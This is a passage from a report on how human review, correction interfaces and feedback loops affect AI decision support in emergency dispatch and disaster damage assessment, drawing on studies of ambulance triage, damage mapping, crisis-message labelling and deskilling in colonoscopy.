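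On the earlier questions, however, conversation also helped students accept correct advice. Among students who did not learn the right answers along the way, the AI persuaded 81% when it was right and they were wrong, and 48% when it was wrong and they were right. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Conversation gave students arguments they could judge to some extent, which a bare hint did not.

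As with commands and flags, the better form depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the person. If that share is *q*, the share of disagreements that end in a correct answer is:

after a conversation: 0.81 × *q* + 0.52 × (1 − *q*)

after a hint: 0.25 × *q* + 0.68 × (1 − *q*)

Conversation leads to more correct answers than hints when *q* is above about 22%, and hints do better below that. The Swedish ambulance tool was right in roughly 60% of the cases where dispatchers overrode it, so being able to discuss its choice might have helped them. In Copenhagen, following the alerts that dispatchers had not fully acted on would have been right only about 3% of the time, so a system that argued persuasively for those alerts would have led to many more needless responses.

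This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally serious and assumes that dispatchers would respond as the students did, so it can only suggest a direction. The researchers also told the AI which answer to defend, and an assistant that admits when its evidence is weak might persuade fewer people when it is wrong. Persuasion also depends on the subject. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed with ChatGPT or another person how to split a possible £97 prize with a charity, and neither kind of advice changed how they split it.

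Feedback had the largest effect on whether students learned when to believe the AI. When they saw the right answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 67% of them on the last question, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Dispatchers often don't learn how a case ended, so they are more like the students without feedback.

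For a live call, these results favour short factual questions over a discussion of whether the software is right. The dispatcher can ask when someone last updated the map of Mill Lane and check the answer in seconds. A damage analyst with an hour to decide where to send a team can have a longer exchange, provided each answer links to the image or message it is based on.

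## Interfaces that let people correct the system

An analyst who opens the image behind an answer and finds the answer wrong needs a way to change it. A *correction interface* lets a person change an output or send the system a label marking the output as wrong. A button marked "wrong" could do any of three things, and the screen may not show which.

| What the correction changes | Example | What can still go wrong |
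|---|---|---|
| One record | A paramedic changes "15 milligrams" to "50 milligrams" in a patient's record. | The software can make the same mistake with the next patient. |
| The output for the current incident | An analyst moves misplaced building outlines on a damage map and runs the model again. | The model is the same, so misplaced outlines will cause the same errors in the next disaster. |
| The model | Volunteers label 200 messages, and the software retrains on them. | Wrong labels can make the model worse for every later message. |

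### Correcting one patient record

Seattle's fire department is piloting an app from Corti that transcribes what ambulance crews and patients say to each other. The pilot began in August 2026, is due to last at least six months, and is separate from the AI that the department uses on live emergency calls. According to the City of Seattle's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), crews check the app's work twice:

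1. The crew takes notes by hand, as before, while the app transcribes the conversation.
2. A crew member compares the transcript with the notes and corrects it.
3. A language model picks out set items, such as blood pressure and medication, and links each one to the transcript.
4. A crew member checks the items, corrects them if necessary and pastes them into the patient record.

A footnote allows a slightly different order, which the department will document during the pilot. This order has the advantage that a correction to the transcript carries through to every item the language model takes from it. The later check is for mistakes the language model adds, such as listing a father's heart attack as the patient's own.

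Two checks may catch fewer transcription errors than they seem to. If each caught 80% of errors independently, only 4% would get past both. But the same tired person may do both checks, and someone who overlooked "15" in the transcript will probably overlook it again in the form. If the second check caught only 20% of the errors the first one missed, 16% of all errors would get through.

The city treats the handwritten notes as the source of truth, which gives crews something independent to compare the transcript with. Yet one purpose of the app is to improve on those notes. Crews can't write down a blood pressure while they are taking it, so the times in their notes are often estimates. A crew member who changes the transcript to match the notes could replace a correct time with a wrong one, and the pilot apparently keeps no audio to show which is right. If crews start writing less because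 the app is running, they will have less to check the transcript against.

The system locks the patient record once a crew member has finished it. Medical staff can add corrections later but normally can't delete the original entry. Corti does not train the model on the data that crews enter, so none of these corrections retrain it. The company and the department may still analyse the data together for "app improvement". Not training on this data protects patients' privacy and stops one crew's mistaken correction from affecting other patients. The drawback is that if the app gets a drug name wrong, it will probably make the same mistake days later, even after it has been corrected.

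### Changing the output for one incident

In 2024, researchers from Texas A&M University used a model to assess building damage in drone images from Hurricanes Debby and Helene in Florida. The model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025). The researchers inspected all of its output before emergency managers received it.

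They had good reason to, because the model had a macro F1 score of 0.554 on images from disasters that were not in its training data. For each of five damage categories, this score combines precision (the share of images the model put in the category that belonged there) with recall (the share of images belonging in the category that the model put there), then averages the results. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.175.

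Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, describe how researchers in the same deployment corrected the model's output without retraining it. The model takes the outline of each building from an existing map, and at Dekle Beach the outlines did not line up with the drone image. The researchers made 13 adjustments by hand, which moved 46 outlines into place, and ran the model again. This changed 39.1% of the damage labels, or about 18 buildings. Relabelling those buildings one at a time would have taken more work and left the outlines misaligned.

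That correction came after the field teams had left, too late to help the response. During the response, the team had only a low-resolution copy of the image, because the connection in the field was too weak for the full version. The researchers judged the model's map from this copy invalid and withheld it. When they later ran the model on the full image, 82.6% of the labels differed, so withholding the map was better than trying to correct it.

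The maps were slow because images took about a day to reach the researchers, not because of the model. An hour of careful correction would therefore have added little to the wait. Few people at the scene could open specialised map files, so the team added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. These are easier to read, but a manager who knows that a house is still standing cannot send that information back through a PDF.

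Emergency staff may not look for such errors. Manzini and colleagues trained 91 practitioners to use the system and received only one question about how they had evaluated the model. Most wanted to know whether its output would fit into their existing work. The researchers therefore had to do the checking themselves, and they may not be available in a larger disaster.

### Retraining a model during a disaster

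Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response (AIDR) is a free platform that sorts Twitter messages during a crisis with the help of volunteers. *Engineering Crowdsourced Stream Processing Systems* (Imran, Lykourentzou and colleagues, 2013) explains why it needs both people and software. During Hurricane Sandy, people posted up to 16,000 tweets a minute. If each volunteer read one tweet every five seconds, keeping up would take more than 1,300 volunteers. A model trained on an earlier crisis is fast enough, but *Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency* (2014) reports that such models lose substantial accuracy in a new crisis, even when the two crises have several things in common.

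Retraining for the new disaster works roughly like this:

1. Coordinators choose keywords and categories, such as shelter or food, and the software collects matching messages.
2. Volunteers label a first batch. According to *Intelligent Disaster Response via Social Media Analysis* (2017), AIDR can start with as few as 200 messages.
3. The model learns which words and phrases go with each category and sorts the remaining messages.
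4. The software selects the messages whose category is least certain, and volunteers label those.
5. The model retrains, and the team tests it on labelled messages that it kept out of the training. If the result is not good enough, the team repeats the last two steps.

Letting the software choose which cases people label is called *active learning*. If *p* is the model's estimate of the chance that a message belongs to a category, a simple selection rule is to pick the messages with the highest value of:

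uncertainty = 1 − |2*p* − 1|

The value is 0 when the model is certain either way and 1 when *p* is 50%. Here are four invented messages from a flood, with the model's estimate that each is a request for rescue:

| Message | *p* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| "Two of us trapped on the roof, send help" | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| "Water's at the door, who has a boat?" | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| "Grandad refuses to leave his house" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
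| "Nan's oxygen runs out at six" | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Volunteers with time for two messages would label the ones about the boat and the grandfather. Following the rule, they would leave the urgent message about the oxygen unread, because the model gives it the wrong label with high confidence. To find errors like this, volunteers also have to label some randomly chosen messages. The rule can waste their time too, because if 300 people repost the question about the boat, every copy scores 0.90.

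The test at the end of each round can be small. In *A Pipeline for Post-Crisis Twitter Data Acquisition* (2018), researchers labelled 600 tweets, used 60% for training and tested each new version of the model on the other 40%. About 80 of those 240 test tweets were about the event of interest, a shooting in Las Vegas. If a model found 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, so a small improvement from one round to the next could be luck. The test messages must also be a fair sample of all messages, because testing only on messages with the most uncertain classifications would make the model look worse than it is.

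AIDR was widely used. The UN's humanitarian coordination office used it after the Nepal earthquake and Typhoon Hagupit, according to *Twitter as a Lifeline* (2016), and *Cross-Language Domain Adaptation for Classifying Crisis-Related Short Messages* (2016) mentions more than 800 collections of messages made with it. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, reports that AIDR reached an AUC of 80% after an earthquake in Pakistan, meaning it ranked a relevant message above an irrelevant one in 80% of pairs. This figure measures how well AIDR sorted messages and is only indirect evidence that help arrived sooner.

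Labels from one disaster are hard to reuse in the next, partly because each team defines its own categories. *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (2026) describes CrisisBench, which combines eight labelled collections by merging similar categories. Merging loses some distinctions. For example, if one category covered both people who need shelter and people who offer it, the work volunteers had done to separate the two would be lost.

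### Damage maps that retrain within hours

Robinson, Nsutezo and colleagues at Microsoft used the same kind of loop on satellite images after a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023 (*Rapid building damage assessment workflow*, 2023). They labelled 153 examples: 71 undamaged buildings, 48 damaged ones and 34 patches of background. They trained a model on these and ran it over the whole town, then compared its output with 250 randomly chosen buildings that they had labelled separately. Their procedure repeats the labelling and training until the output is acceptable. The work took less than two hours per image, and the American Red Cross received estimates for 1,347 buildings two days after the tornado.

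The same laboratory has since built HASTE, a platform that analysts can use without programming. The platform and its predecessors have supported 31 disaster responses (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026, *HASTE*). Analysts can draw shapes on the image and retrain a detailed model, which takes one to two hours per round. They can also click on individual buildings to mark them as damaged or intact, and a simpler model rescores the other buildings within seconds.

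HASTE does not yet select uncertain buildings for labelling, so analysts choose which ones to label. This lets them correct high-confidence errors that the uncertainty rule would miss, such as a whole street of intact houses marked as damaged. With the slower method, they can draw one rough shape around a clearly undamaged area, and the training then penalises any damage the model predicts there.

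The first few labels help the most. In tests on images from past disasters, the best models for the faster method reached an AUC of 0.84 with 1% of the available labels (a few dozen buildings per disaster) and 0.92 with half of them.

| Event | Precision | Recall | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, Rolling Fork, 2023 | 86% | 80% | Inspections on the ground |
| Wildfire, Lahaina, 2023 | 96% | 99% | People's reading of the image |
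| Hurricane, Black River, Jamaica, 2025 | 82% | 96% | People's reading of the image |
| Hurricane, Montego Bay, Jamaica, 2025 | 71% | 86% | People's reading of the image |
| Cyclone, Toamasina, Madagascar, 2026 | 79% | 97% | People's reading of the image |

The Lahaina map was ready four hours after the image became available, but only the Rolling Fork figures show how well a map matched conditions on the ground. When the researchers compared the Rolling Fork map with their own reading of the image, precision was 96%, meaning that about 4 of every 100 buildings marked as damaged looked intact. In the comparison with ground inspections, 14 of every 100 were counted as wrongly marked. Some of that gap may come from definitions, because the ground comparison counted only major damage and destruction.

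An outside team found a much larger problem in the laboratory's map of damage from the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. The map detected only 43% of damaged health facilities, although it correctly left 94% of undamaged ones unmarked. Its agreement with a similar Google map was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Labelling more buildings would not fix the missed damage, which Robinson and colleagues attribute to rubble that fell outside a building's outline, where the software does not count it towards that building.

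Cloud can also hide damage. In Black River it covered 65,000 of 110,000 buildings, and HASTE marked the covered buildings as unknown. If the map had left them blank, responders could have taken them for intact.

### When labellers disagree

Retraining helps only if most of the new labels are right. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels for 15,814 buildings that both satellites and drones had photographed around the same time after three hurricanes. Labellers used the same damage scale for both, but the labels differed for at least 29% of the buildings. Labels from two satellite images of the same building differed in only 7.4% of cases, so most of the disagreement probably comes from what each kind of image shows. The satellite labels generally indicated less damage.

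If a building has only one true damage category, at least one label must be wrong whenever the satellite and drone labels differ. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 29%, so at least one set is wrong 14.5% of the time or more.

These labels had also gone through far more review than an analyst could manage during a disaster. Reviewers rejected or edited 41.3% of the satellite image tiles, and a committee then changed 23.9% of the individual labels. After Hurricane Laura in Louisiana, people made similar mistakes when judging damage in drone images, which led to the demolition of houses that could have been repaired.

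Text messages are also hard to label. In *Closing the Knowledge Gap in Designing Data Annotation Interfaces*, Ara, Salemi and colleagues (2024) examined 909 tweets about Hurricane Ian that an expert and a beginner had labelled differently. The expert's label was correct for 459 tweets, the beginner's for 392, and neither for the other 58. A team that always used the expert's label would have mislabelled almost half of these tweets.

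### Three screens for labelling messages

Ara and colleagues then tested whether a better screen could help beginners. Thirteen volunteers from a community emergency team each labelled 120 tweets, 40 on each of three screens. They decided whether each tweet was about transport or damaged infrastructure that mattered to the response.

- *Highlight* coloured words that suggested a tweet did or did not belong to the category.
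- *Reasoning* showed arguments for and against, written by a language model.
- *Context* marked words that had confused earlier labellers and explained background that they had missed.

| | Highlight | Reasoning | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| Minutes for 40 tweets | 16.6 | 25.2 | 23.1 |
| Minutes for 200 tweets at that pace | 83 | 126 | 115 |
| Volunteers' rating for accuracy (1 to 7) | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
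| Volunteers' rating for speed (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but Highlight was significantly faster than either of the other screens. Yet the volunteers rated Context best for both accuracy and speed. A centre that chose a screen by asking its staff would have picked Context, which took about half an hour longer per 200 labels than Highlight, with no measurable gain in accuracy.

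Earlier beginners had labelled all of the tweets wrongly, so low scores were to be expected. Still, guessing on a yes-or-no question would give about 50%. The study had no plain screen for comparison, so it can't show whether any of the three helped. The researchers also built Context's hints from the same disagreements they used in the test, an advantage it would not have in a real disaster.

### How suggestions put the model's errors into the labels

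Many labelling screens show the model's answer, which the labeller only has to confirm. This is faster, but if labellers accept a wrong answer, the model trains on its own mistake.

Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of buildings, and labellers accept all of its right answers and correct half of its wrong ones. Then 10% of the new labels are wrong. Labellers working without suggestions might make as many mistakes, but theirs would be more varied and partly cancel out in training. The accepted mistakes all match what the model already predicts, so retraining reinforces them.

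The test of the new model can fail for the same reason. If labellers also see the model's answers when they label the test cases, then:

measured accuracy = true accuracy + (1 − true accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

In the example, this gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The team would believe the model was right about 90% of buildings when it was right about 80%.

Active learning makes suggestions riskier because it selects the cases where the model's answer is least reliable. If the model is wrong about half of those cases and labellers again accept half of the wrong answers, a quarter of the new labels are wrong.

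The evidence that this happens in disaster work is indirect. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment with extra time, as reported by Domfeh and Dancy, people disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Even with 25 seconds, they went along with a third of the wrong predictions, though some would have made the same mistake without the AI. Ara and colleagues' volunteers spent about 25 seconds on each tweet when using the fastest screen.

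HASTE's faster method colours every building green or red according to the model's current estimate while the analyst is still labelling. The colours make errors easy to find, but they also show the analyst an answer before the analyst has judged the building. Robinson and colleagues do not report testing whether this affects the labels. Hiding the colours whenever someone labels buildings for the test would be a simple precaution. Similarly, in Manzini and colleagues' comparison, the people labelling satellite images never saw the drone images or labels.

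### What correcting a system does to trust

People who correct a system may come to think less of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 online workers 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly marked human faces. The researchers had placed the marks themselves, with errors in 18 of the photographs. All participants judged whether each photograph was marked correctly. Some also had to correct the errors, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections after each round of 30 photographs. Over the three rounds, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

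Participants who corrected the system's errors rated it as less accurate and trusted it less than those who did not, whether or not it improved. The effect on trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation between participants. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember an error better after working to fix it, and that participants may also have found the extra work a nuisance. Participants had to correct every error, so the effect could differ where correction is optional.

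People may keep using a system even if they trust it less. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people are more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output. An analyst might think poorly of a damage map and still use it because its errors are easy to fix.

Whether lower trust does harm depends on how much people trusted the system before. Lower trust could help an analyst who accepts every building marked red on a map. But in Copenhagen, where most cardiac arrest alerts were false, a dispatcher who had to report each false alert might become even more likely to dismiss a correct one.

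These experiments were too short to show what happens when people correct a system day after day. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants took about 14 minutes, and Ara and colleagues' volunteers labelled for a little over an hour. In their review, Domfeh and Dancy warn that platforms such as AIDR depend on a steady supply of volunteers, who get tired of labelling. They call for long-term studies and tests in live deployments. Their discussion of repeated labelling rests mainly on AIDR, so it gives little evidence of how long people keep correcting a system or how carefully they do it.

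If people lose trust in a model because they remember the errors they fixed, showing them how it does on other cases might help. HASTE displays the model's results on held-out buildings beside the map while the analyst works. An analyst who has just corrected ten buildings in a row could see that the model is right about most of the others, but the results are only reliable if whoever labelled the held-out buildings hadn't seen the model's answers.

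## How advice changes later data and human skill

Advice can change a system's future training data even if nobody corrects an output. If software helps a dispatcher decide that a caller needs no ambulance, no crew measures that caller's pulse or temperature, and the centre may never learn whether the caller was seriously ill. People who use the advice may also learn from it, get out of practice or pick up its mistakes.

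### What happens to the records of diverted calls

Suppose a centre receives 1,000 similar calls about dizziness, and 50 of the callers are seriously ill. Dispatchers follow the software's recommendations, sending ambulances to 400 callers and diverting the other 600 to a clinic or telephone advice. The database has no code for "outcome unknown", so it stores every diverted call as not serious.

| | Calls | Seriously ill | Recorded as seriously ill |
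|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance sent | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Diverted | 600 | 30 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **50 (5%)** | **20 (2%)** |

In this example the seriously ill are equally common in both groups, so the recorded rate is simply:

recorded rate = true rate × share of callers assessed = 5% × 40% = 2%

A model retrained on these records would estimate the risk for dizziness calls at 2%. If the centre then diverted 800 of the next 1,000, the records would show 1%. Another type of call with a true risk of 3%, for which the centre always sends an ambulance, would rank above dizziness. An ordinary accuracy test would not expose the problem, because the test records have the same gap and would match the model's 2% estimate.

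Some mistakes show up without anyone looking for them. If 10 of the 30 seriously ill callers ring again and get an ambulance, and the centre links each caller's second call to their first, the recorded rate rises to 3%.

The centre could instead train only on the 400 assessed calls. That gives the right answer here only because dispatchers diverted the same proportion of serious and minor cases, which they would normally try to avoid. Suppose the software has the caller's answers to a questionnaire, while the dispatcher also hears the caller's voice. When the answers are mild, the dispatcher sends an ambulance only if the voice is alarming.

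| Caller's answers | Calls | Seriously ill | Ambulances sent | Seriously ill among those assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Alarming | 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 1,000 | 150 (15%) |

A model trained only on assessed patients would learn that mild answers are twice as dangerous as alarming ones.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found signs of this reversal in data from a hospital emergency department. They trained three models to predict from heart tracings which patients would need a stent or bypass surgery. Only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test of the heart's arteries had a usable record of whether they needed either procedure. Among those patients, the models reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77. Among patients without the test, the AUC for serious heart problems or death within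 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48. An AUC below 0.5 means the models tended to give higher scores to patients who stayed well than to those who did not.

The outcomes differ between the two groups, which could explain part of the drop. But a model trained only on blocked arteries, which often show on a tracing, scored 0.71 for the same 30-day outcome in the same untested patients. One trained on unstable angina, which can leave the tracing normal, scored 0.31. Doctors had presumably tested many patients with normal tracings because of their symptoms, which the model had no information about.

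### The same gap in ambulance data

The Swedish ambulance tool began as a model with this kind of gap in its data. In *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019) started with 68,668 dispatch records and excluded 44% of them, including 6,340 patients whom the ambulance did not transport and 4,529 who did not go to an emergency department. Many of these patients were probably less ill than the rest, and the paper suggests using such scores to refer low-risk patients elsewhere. Of the patients who remained, 52% went on to a hospital ward. The figure would have been about 45% if the data had included the untransported patients and none of them had needed a ward.

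*The Safety INdEx of Prehospital On Scene Triage (SINEPOST) study* (Miles, Jacques and colleagues, 2022) developed a model to help UK crews decide whom to take to hospital, using data from patients whom crews had already taken there. Data from a child maltreatment hotline are limited in a similar way, because outcomes are known only for the cases staff decide to investigate. In simulations based on this situation, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that every method that learned from outcomes did worse when outcomes for the uninvestigated cases were missing.

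Sometimes the recorded outcome is a decision that advice can influence. *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services*, a study from Singapore, criticises an earlier London model for using transport to hospital as its measure of severity. If crews transported a patient because they saw a high score, the score would appear correct even if the patient was not very ill. The Swedish tool also predicts crew decisions, such as driving with lights and sirens. During the trial, crews did not know whether the dispatcher had seen the tool's advice, which reduced the risk that the advice would influence their decisions.

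*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a self-fulfilling loop and gives the example of a model that predicts death. After a cardiac arrest, a poor prognosis may lead doctors to withdraw life support, and then nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered. In dispatch, the opposite could also happen. If a high risk score brings a fast ambulance and the patient survives, a model retrained on that outcome could rate similar calls as fairly safe.

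*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a feedback loop in which a system's decisions raised or lowered the chance of the predicted outcome by 20%, and the model retrained on the results. The model started out unbiased, but its estimates moved away from people's original characteristics until the error settled at about 0.2, in opposite directions for two groups. The error stopped growing because each decision had a limited effect.

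There appears to be no published case of a dispatch model going wrong because it was retrained on calls it had helped to divert. The Swedish trial's model showed no lasting drift through two rounds of retraining, but the trial tested the order in which patients got ambulances, not whether they got one. The gap in the data is real, and arithmetic and simulation establish the feedback loop, but its effect on a working dispatch model is still a plausible risk.

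### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest fix is to record diverted calls as "unknown" instead of "not serious". This prevents the false 2%, but it leaves the centre with no information about the diverted callers.

To get that information, staff could phone all 600 diverted callers a few days later. At five minutes each, this would take 50 hours for every 1,000 calls. The callers who don't answer may be the ones who are in hospital or have died. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* warns that following up 100,000 or more patients a year may not be feasible for an emergency department. It describes using triggers, such as an unplanned return within 3, 7 or 14 days, to choose which cases to review. In *Development of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*, Packendorff, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) developed a list of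 triggers for Swedish ambulance services, because incident reports can miss harm. A return-visit trigger would miss patients who don't come back, including anyone who died at home.

Linking dispatch records to hospital and death records covers more people with less staff time, but the links often fail. Even in Sweden, where residents have a personal identity number, 3,357 of the 68,668 records in the 2019 study lacked a single valid number, and another 5,387 had no matching hospital record. Death records are more complete, but only 1.2% of the patients in that study died within two days, and the rate among diverted callers should be lower.

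Sending a random sample of cases to full assessment gives the most reliable answer. If the centre sent crews to 30 of the 600 callers it would otherwise have diverted, they would find 1.5 seriously ill patients on average. Each of the 30 represents 20 diverted callers, so the estimate for the whole group would average 30, the true number. To estimate the 5% rate to within about 2 percentage points, the centre would need roughly 460 such assessments, which would take about 15 batches of 1,000 calls. About 23 of those crews would reach a seriously ill patient whom the centre would otherwise have diverted, while the other 437 would attend people who were not seriously ill and be unavailable to other callers during that time.

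Random selection also makes statistical correction possible. Schubert and colleagues simulated a correction that gives more weight to patients who were unlikely to be tested. The correction failed when it used only the information available to the model, but worked when it used the true chance of being tested. A centre that selects patients at random knows this chance because it sets it.

Washington DC has shown that a 911 centre can randomise calls, although its trial did not involve AI. *911 Nurse Triage Line substantially reduces unnecessary ambulance dispatches* (The Lab @ DC, 2022) reports that the call-taker's computer randomly selected half of 6,053 calls that seemed minor, and the call-taker could transfer those callers to a nurse. An ambulance went to 56% of those callers and 97% of the others. The researchers could track visits to doctors and emergency departments only for the 51%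 of callers covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The reported results describe the use of services, so they do not show how many seriously ill callers the nurse line diverted. A dispatch centre could use the same design to find out if it recorded what the crews found.

Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) did this for patients treated after cardiac arrest, whose recovery may depend on whether doctors continue treatment. A panel could do the same for emergency calls by listening to the recordings. The review would take skilled staff away from other work, and a panel that knows the software's score may simply agree with it.

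Finally, a centre can judge the tool by an outcome it was not trained on, as the Swedish trial did with vital signs. But staff record vital signs only for people they examine, so a centre that diverts callers also needs random assessments or linked records.

### Learning from the tool or losing practice

The best-known evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

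| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6.0 percentage points in examinations without AI has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points and remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

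The last row suggests another explanation, that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. If the doctors had only lost skill at working alone, the software should have brought detection back to at least its old level. Detection with AI was lower than that, though chance could explain the difference. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

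Much of the fall also came from five female doctors, whose detection rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell by 2.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. In a reply to letters about the study, the researchers said it was meant to generate hypotheses.

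A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and counted those in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
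|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but the gain that remained after they stopped using it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people work alone again.

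People may also learn from such a tool. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. The study covered only six doctors, so ordinary differences between them could explain the result.

A service may accept some loss of practice if staff do something more useful with the time. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation. They consider it unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the software is missing or wrong. This matters in dispatch because the software is sometimes missing. In the Copenhagen trial, about a quarter of the calls never went through the cardiac arrest software.

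The software can also change whom a service hires. *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* describes older, rule-based software for handling emergency calls in England. Call-handlers needed no clinical background and received 12 days of training on the software. Such staff may not lose any skill by using it, but they have little clinical knowledge to fall back on.

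### Bias that remains when the software is off

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) describes three experiments in which people classified images in a simulated medical task. Some had help from an AI that made systematic errors. When these participants later worked alone, they made the same errors as the AI.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used a similar task in its tissue-sample experiments, described earlier, with 616 participants. In one version, a sample showed an invented disease if it had more dark cells than light ones. Participants classified 60 images, with a biased AI in most groups, and then 25 more without it. The task was easy enough that they could have noticed the AI's errors and ignored them.

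People warned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time took on less of its bias than people told that it was right 80% of the time. Even after a warning, however, people in the third experiment who had worked with the AI made more errors than people who had never had its help.

These experiments are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy studies because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random. They are weaker evidence about professionals, since the participants in the first 2026 experiment were students with an average age of 18.5. An experiment with 25 images also cannot show whether a bias lasts for weeks. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believed that the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria.

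If dispatchers learned a tool's bias, their decisions could put it back into the training data. Suppose software underrates breathing problems described by callers who speak little English. Dispatchers who had learned to do the same would divert more of these callers even with the tool switched off, and the calls would look safe because their outcomes would be missing from the data. Using dispatchers' judgments as training labels would not help, because those judgments would contain the same error.

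### What a dispatch centre would need to log

The colonoscopy and tissue-sample studies come from outside emergency response. The only direct evidence on dispatchers appears to be the Swedish trial, in which decisions made without the tool did not measurably improve or worsen over almost four years. But the dispatchers had little exposure to the advice. The server assigned 969 situations to the tool group, or about 21 a month across the participating centres, which may have been too few to teach dispatchers much or put them out of practice.

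The lack of feedback on how cases ended also makes it harder to learn from a tool. In Oslo, Jamtli and colleagues found that a high workload left dispatchers less able to discuss and debrief calls.

| Possible effect | Evidence so far | What the centre would log |
|---|---|---|
| Missing outcomes distort the model | Arithmetic, simulations and hospital data | Score, model version, decision, reason for diversion, and whether anyone later assessed the caller |
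| Advice changes the recorded outcome | Simulation | Whether the crew saw the score, when it arrived, and vital signs before treatment |
| Dispatchers learn from the tool | Small study of trainee doctors | Each dispatcher's decisions without advice, from before the tool arrived |
| Dispatchers lose practice | Conflicting studies of doctors | The same decisions, with workload, type of call and recent use of the tool |
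| Dispatchers take on the tool's bias | Experiments outside dispatch | Errors without advice on the kinds of call the tool gets wrong, before and after its introduction |

To measure the three effects on dispatchers, the centre needs some decisions made without advice, and it should choose those calls at random. If staff switch the tool off only on quiet nights, a difference in results may be due to the lower number of calls. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

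Live calls alone may not provide enough data to show whether dispatchers have become less accurate without advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point fall from the Swedish control group's accuracy of 62.5%, a centre would need about 1,050 decisions made without advice before it introduced the tool and another 1,050 afterwards. The Swedish trial collected 585 in nearly four years. Simulated calls would be a practical supplement, because every dispatcher could answer the same ones before the centre introduces the tool and again each year, and the correct answers would be known in advance.

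## When a human decision can stop an error: organisation and law

A dispatcher who has stayed in practice can recognise bad advice and still fail to stop it. There may be no time to check, the service's rules may forbid overruling the software, or the crew may never hear that somebody did. A review therefore stops an error only if three things happen in turn:

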